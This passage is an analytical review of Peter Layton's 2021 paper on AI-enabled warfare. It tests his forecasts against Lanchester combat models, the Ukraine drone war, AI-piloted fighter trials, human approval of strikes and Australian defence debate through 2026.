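Layton argues that numbers matter both at sea and in the air, on the basis of Lanchester's square law. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, applied mathematics to air combat in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the law from two equations. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green aircraft still flying. Each red aircraft destroys r green ones in a unit of time, and each green aircraft destroys g red ones:

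dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant during the fight. Red wins if this quantity is positive, and green wins if it is negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft it has.

Layton takes his example from The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013), in which twenty aircraft fight ten that are equally good. After the smaller side has lost all ten, the larger side has √(400 − 100) ≈ 17 left, so it has lost about three.

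The law makes cheap drones look attractive. Suppose, in an example that is not Layton's, that a drone is a quarter as effective as a crewed fighter. Twenty drones would have a strength of ¼ × 20² = 100, the same as ten fighters. Drones would then be the better purchase if each cost less than half as much as a fighter.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists three conditions that this result requires: the two sides are exposed to each other, every unit can aim directly at the enemy, and neither side receives reinforcements. MacKay adds that all units must fight at once, and shows how much a smaller force can gain by dividing a larger one. If the drones in the illustration arrived in two groups of ten, one after the other, the ten fighters would destroy both groups and have about seven aircraft left.

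In other conditions, such as when both sides fire into an area without being able to aim at individual targets, strength rises only in proportion to numbers. This is called the linear law. Under it, the twenty drones would equal only five fighters, and it would take forty drones to match ten fighters.

Air battles have been closer to the linear law. Horwood and colleagues estimated the exponent on each side's numbers, which is two under the square law and one under the linear law. For the Battle of Britain they found 0.8 for the defending Royal Air Force and 1.3 for the Luftwaffe. For the Pacific war they found 0.9 for Japan, which they treat as the defender, and 1.3 for the United States. Massing aircraft gave the attackers a modest advantage and the defenders none. Most of the data combined many separate fights, which probably made the difference between attack and defence look smaller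 than it was.

These findings contradict Layton's claim that the square law governs air combat and makes numbers important in defence as well as attack. They fit better with his proposal for drones that disrupt a raid, which does not require the defender to outnumber the attacker.

Drone battles may follow rules other than Lanchester's law, so a planner could not safely use that law alone to work out how many drones equal a fighter. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated one swarm attacking a valuable target and another defending it, and varied the range and firing rate of the swarms' weapons. Simple formulas described the simulated results, but the researchers could not have guessed those formulas beforehand. They regard checking the simulation against real drones as a separate task.

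### Layton's reservations

All these concepts require many AI systems to work together, and Layton doubts that they would. Developers usually build each system for one purpose, with its own software and hardware. Some systems will change as they learn, and allies will bring their own. He warns that a "fog of systems" might replace the fog of war. Ordinary equipment already has this problem. The F-22 and F-35 fighters, both made by Lockheed Martin, cannot communicate over their own data links.

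Layton's remedy is common data standards and a shared cloud, meaning remote computers that all the forces can use. But he expects combat systems to remain vulnerable to cyberattack, and sharing more of them could let one successful intrusion do wider damage.

An enemy can also take an uncrewed craft, since nobody is aboard to resist. China's navy seized a US underwater glider in the South China Sea as an American ship tried to recover it, and later gave it back. Houthi forces captured a US underwater vehicle off Yemen in January 2018. Iran copied an American reconnaissance drone it had recovered. Layton therefore suggests using commercial equipment on peacetime missions, even where secret equipment would work better. This could weaken his sensor fields, because an enemy would have months before the war to collect and study the sensors.

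Layton acknowledges that his land concept mostly adds AI to traditional forces. An army designed from the start around sensor fields, cloud computing and machine learning might look very different, but he does not explore that possibility. He bases the concept on his premise that AI will at first serve existing ways of fighting, so the concept cannot count as evidence for that premise.

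## How was the paper received, and how have its forecasts held up?

Published responses to the paper appear to be few. The most official is Reid's foreword, in which he writes that few people have examined AI's role in sea, land and air combat, and that Layton's tentative concepts differ noticeably from those without AI. Reid worked for the department that published the paper, so his view is not independent.

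Layton spread the argument mostly by himself. His versions for RUSI, the Center for International Maritime Security and the US Air Force's Air University reached British and American military readers, but they are not evidence that anyone else agreed with him.

Robbin Laird, an American defence analyst, recommended the paper in *The Next Revolution in Military Affairs?* (2021), calling its conclusion "very helpful and balanced". The recommendation is in a note at the end of a review of another book, published on the website defense.info. Laird quotes Layton at length but doesn't assess any of the six concepts. He highlights Layton's distinction between a kill chain, in which data follows a fixed route from sensor to weapon, and a "kill web", in which software chooses the best of many routes at the time. A kill web can keep working after losing some of its parts.

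A serving Australian Army officer, who signs as Chris, discussed the land concepts in more detail. His article for Grounded Curiosity, *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles in the Land Domain*, compares Layton's two ways of attacking to how Australian troops combined infantry with other arms on the Western Front in 1918. He thinks the differences are a much larger battlefield, fewer places to hide and a more automated decision cycle, which together leave a force less time to move before the enemy destroys it.

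The officer also says that Layton predicts a "stagnant theatre", which is only half of the prediction. Layton expects large-scale operations to become static because armies will depend on their support hubs, but fighting between small units to become more fluid. The officer also gives more weight than Layton does to a massed assault on the enemy's defensive zone, which has more in common with 1918 than Layton's dispersed raids do.

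The officer's article recommends that Australian soldiers, who already learn why things are seen, also learn how things are detected, including by heat, sound, radar, radio and ground vibrations. Units could start practising this at once, without new equipment. The advice is sound whether software or a person watches the sensor, so it depends less on Layton's forecasts than his operational concepts do.

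Neither Laird nor the officer reports that the Australian Defence Force (ADF) has used the concepts, or that the wargames Layton proposed have produced any results.

### What Layton has written since

Layton remained cautious for a while. In the RUSI commentary, he expected future war to look more like today's than many people anticipated. In *Evolution not Revolution*, a study for a German research project on military AI, Layton (2022) described Australia's path in similar terms.

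Layton's tone changed in 2023, when he wrote in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the war in Ukraine was the first major robot war. Australian-made cardboard drones had just attacked a Russian airbase, and the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. He compared the moment to 1906, when the British battleship Dreadnought made all existing warships obsolete. He still expected the vast majority of battlefield robots to be unarmed.

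Layton's later book with Ash Rossiter, *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024), is more guarded. Lieutenant Colonel Tyler Hughes, reviewing it for Air University, reports that Rossiter and Layton do not predict exactly how or when robots will change war. They expect robots to replace some of the people in combat, and think these will probably be small, fairly expendable machines that operate in swarms. Hughes found the book well balanced, and Lewis (2025), in *Book Review*, recommended it to policymakers and senior leaders. The book has had a warmer and more visible reception than the 2021 paper.

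The largest change concerns air power. In Layton's 2021 concept, a few crewed aircraft led the attack on an air defence system while drones scouted and acted as decoys. In *Heterogenous Air Power at War* (2026), Layton told an Australian air force audience that crewed aircraft had become one means among many, alongside rockets, missiles and drones.

His main reason was production. By his rough figures, Russia in mid-2025 was making about two combat aircraft, 7,100 long-range attack drones like the Iranian Shahed, and more than 170,000 small first-person-view (FPV) drones each month. Pilots steer FPV drones through an onboard camera. An F-35 takes 18 months to build and its pilot years to train, while Ukrainian courses train FPV pilots in about 36 days. An air force that loses its crewed aircraft early in a long war may not recover until the war is over.

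In this argument, Layton still wants the large numbers, dispersal and decoys he proposed in 2021. But his concept no longer requires moving every important aircraft between satellite airfields, because drones and missiles can take off from small, scattered launchers.

The talk covers AI much less than the paper does. Layton returns to it when answering a question about how to organise such a force, and suggests the octopus as a model. About a third of an octopus's brain power gives central direction, he says, and the rest lies in arms that can act independently. An air force built this way could lose one part and carry on with the others. He cites India's four-day air war with Pakistan in May 2025. After unexplained losses on the first day, India held back its crewed aircraft and used missiles and drones instead until it had dealt with the problem.

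### Movement under constant observation in Ukraine

Layton forecast in 2021 that cheap sensors and precise fire would make it very dangerous to gather and move forces. The war in Ukraine mostly supports this forecast. According to The Strategist's *Beyond the front line* (2026), the zone where drones could hunt troops was at first about 5 to 10 kilometres deep and has kept growing. Layton describes Ukraine's plan for a "drone wall" some 1,500 kilometres long and 30 to 50 kilometres deep, with attack drones, interceptors, airborne sensors, jammers and supply robots. This closely resembles the no-go zone in his defensive concept. The wall also makes up for a shortage of people. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Ukraine uses drones in place of soldiers it lacks.

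Figures for losses are less certain. Trench Art's *Ukraine Is Building a Nine-Mile-Wide 'Wall' of Drones* quotes a US congressman, Pat Harrigan, who attributes 80% of Russia's daily casualties to FPV drones. The article estimates that Ukraine launches 6,000 to 7,000 drones a day, causing perhaps 800 or more casualties. If those numbers are right, Ukraine launches about eight drones for each Russian casualty, although many of the drones are aimed at vehicles or other drones. Layton expected precision weapons, but Ukraine seems to make up for frequent misses by using large numbers of cheap drones.

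AI plays a smaller part in this than the paper would suggest. FPV pilots sit near the front wearing goggles and usually find the target and steer the drone themselves. Russian forces avoid jamming by controlling some drones through fibre-optic cables up to 40 kilometres long, which requires no AI.

Software does help with parts of the flight. EDR Magazine's *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* describes small drones that navigate without satellite signals, using algorithms trained on images of the area. Other software helps a drone home in on its target. The magazine partly infers how common this homing software is from videos in which a box appears around the vehicle under attack, so its evidence is indirect. It also reports that Ukraine's Saker drone uses AI to locate and identify targets, the task at the centre of Layton's argument.

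Layton's forecast about movement has held up better than his explanation for it, because people watching camera feeds have done much of the target-finding he expected machine learning to do. The figures for casualties and the depth of the danger zone also do not show whether AI has shortened the time between detecting a target and hitting it.

Glide bombs, like drones, endanger troops who gather in one place. In RUSI's *‘The key to success is in the sky’* (2025), an analyst names Russian glide bombs among the things that most affect Ukraine's ability to hold the line. Russia drops hundreds of them a week, largely from crewed Su-34 aircraft. This also weighs against Layton's more recent view of crewed aircraft, although he notes that they release these bombs from long range to stay away from air defences.

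Movement has not stopped either. The Australian Army Research Centre accepts that drones make manoeuvre harder, but rejects the claim that they have made tanks obsolete and the front permanently static. *The Illusion of Transparency* disputes the idea of a transparent battlefield, using Ukraine's August 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region as evidence. It argues that Russian forces had a great deal of raw data, but that data alone does not reveal what an enemy intends. This is a problem for both the "predict" step in Layton's decision cycle and his forecast that the battlefield would become transparent.

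Kunertova and Herzog (2025) compared expert and media claims about new weapons with the weapons' performance in Ukraine. They found that cheap drones and publicly available intelligence had changed combat without revolutionizing it. In 2021 Layton expected AI to serve existing ways of fighting, and the finding supports that view more than his 2023 view.

### AI-flown fighters

Layton thought building a drone able to dogfight looked like a "straightforward engineering task". His evidence was a 2020 DARPA contest in which AI repeatedly beat an experienced human pilot, with both flying simulated F-16s. The AI had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Layton warned that the result might differ in the physical world, and noted that the United States planned to repeat the contest with full-size aircraft in 2024.

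The real flights came a little earlier, in September 2023, when AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 but did not disclose who won. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests that the engineering was less straightforward than Layton expected.

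So AI can fly a fighter in close combat, as Layton forecast, but it is less clear how much that skill is worth in war. Better dogfighting would have gained little in one 2025 engagement between India and Pakistan. According to Layton's talk, the two sides exchanged more than 100 missiles beyond visual range, and their crewed aircraft stayed in their own airspace.

Cheap interceptor drones came into use sooner. Forces in Ukraine use FPV drones against helicopters and other drones, which is close to Layton's proposal for small air-defence drones that need no runway. Unlike most of the drones he proposed, these are weapons, and people generally fly them.

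### Who approves a strike?

Layton's defensive concept has commanders approve targets before weapons fire. He repeated this expectation in *US military plans to unleash thousands of autonomous war robots*, an article that Griffith University republished in 2023. He noted that the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had promised a "responsible and ethical approach" to autonomous systems, and inferred that any system able to kill would still need formal authorisation from a human.

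US policy, as described in The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, requires senior officials to review weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. That review covers a type of weapon, so the requirement doesn't imply that a person will approve each shot.

In the Lowy Institute article, published at about the same time, Layton compares armed robots to artillery and landmines because the robots will usually kill outside the sight or control of the people who activate them. The two articles are consistent only if humans can give their authorisation at launch, before anyone knows exactly what the robot will hit. His 2021 concept is stricter, because the commander approves a list of targets that the software has already located.

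Most drone AI in Ukraine still leaves the choice of target to a person. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group, reported in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets and still relied on people. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, however, says that software for recognising targets and guiding the final approach had come into widespread use in Russian drones, and calls 2025 a turning point. Both accounts can be true, because software may recognise a truck without being able to tell which side it belongs to.

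Homing software already reduces human control, even when a pilot picks the target. Once the drone is flying itself and the radio link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target reduces control further, since the person who launched it may never see the target.

This difference matters in judging the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia that Moffett describes. The software may have chosen the three victims, or an operator may have chosen a target and then lost contact with the drone. Nobody could stop the attack in either case, but only the first would be a clear example of a machine deciding whom to strike. Determining which happened would require evidence from the drones or their operators.

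Human approval of strikes is therefore still common, but it has not become the firm rule that Layton expected.

### Does speed crowd out judgement?

Some critics worry less about autonomous weapons than about how AI's advice affects the people who receive it. The Strategist's article warns that in a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea, faster alerts could press leaders to act before their intelligence is complete. A war might then result from haste and uncertainty without anyone choosing it. The article proposes fixed points at which the software must stop and wait for human review.

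In his 2021 review, Laird argues that in a crisis the choice of target matters as well as the speed of attack. He adds that any plan to strike a major power has to consider how a nuclear-armed opponent will interpret the attack.

Layton's answer is to have a person supply the judgement while AI does the searching. He also expects deception to slow the fighting down.

His own paper gives a reason to doubt the first part of this answer. He writes that operators may stop actively controlling an automated system and merely watch it if it seldom fails and is tiring to monitor. He cites the US Patriot air defence missile, which worked well against ballistic missiles but twice shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing both crews. People were supervising Patriot at the time, but their presence did not prevent the shootdowns.

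The second part of the answer may not apply in a crisis. Deception gives commanders a reason to wait, but a leader who fears an imminent attack may see a confused picture as a reason to strike first. Layton's defence needs its sensors and forecasts running before the war begins, so leaders would be using the system during such a crisis.

Review points would fit into Layton's "agree" step without much change to the rest of the cycle. The same is true of a practice described by Defence Connect, an Australian trade publication, in which AI ranks the options and lets the commander trace each one back to its source data. This would let the commander check the options, but only if there was time.

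### Australian thinking in 2025 and 2026

Australia's military leaders now share Layton's concern about cheap, widely available weapons. In a speech published by the Australian Department of Defence (2026), the Chief of the Defence Force said that long-range strike and uncrewed systems had eroded the protection that distance gave the country. In his 2026 talk, Layton instead emphasises the threat to Australian forces overseas. They often fight there with allies, he says, so they are likely to meet drones like the Shahed, even if few could reach Australia. He is less convinced than some that the country needs extremely long-range weapons.

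There is less agreement about how to organise uncrewed forces. *Aligning for advantage* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), calls for a new ADF joint concept for autonomous warfare that would unite the separate plans of the army, navy and air force. Layton had left joint operations for others to work out, and ASPI was still asking for that work almost five years later. ASPI has also proposed a drone wall across Australia's northern approaches, a proposal that Defence Connect praises. Distances there are far greater than at the Ukrainian front, so most of Ukraine's short-range drones would be of little use.

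An essay on The Forge, a Defence website, dismisses Layton's expectation that AI would at first fit into existing concepts. It accuses Australia of clinging to "evolutionary upgrades" while its adversaries transform war, and urges the country to concentrate on countering enemy AI, the "fool" half of Layton's argument. It also treats ethical debate as a luxury. APLN's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* takes nearly the opposite view of ethical debate and argues that Australia should publish what it will not automate, so that other countries are less likely to assume the worst.

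Training has been slow to follow. The Lowy Institute's *Ukrainian drone strikes show up Australia's out-of-date defences* says that few Australian soldiers see drones on exercises and blames air safety rules for stopping units from experimenting. If so, soldiers have had little chance to practise the skills the officer in Grounded Curiosity recommended in 2021. A two-part UNSW study of drone warfare in Ukraine may help. UNSW (2026) expects it to guide ADF doctrine and force design, and warns against drawing lessons from selected battlefield footage.

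Layton has become more doubtful about how quickly Australia could build the machines. In 2021 he wrote that digital manufacturing might produce large robot air forces on demand. Ukraine has since shown that a country at war can design, test and field a new drone in about three months. But Layton found that Australia, Britain and the United States each took five or six years to reach mass production before and during the Second World War, and he thinks new factories would still need about that long. The Australian plant for naval strike missiles will make at most 100 a year. He suggests that the government pay for spare factories in peacetime and keep them idle until a war starts.
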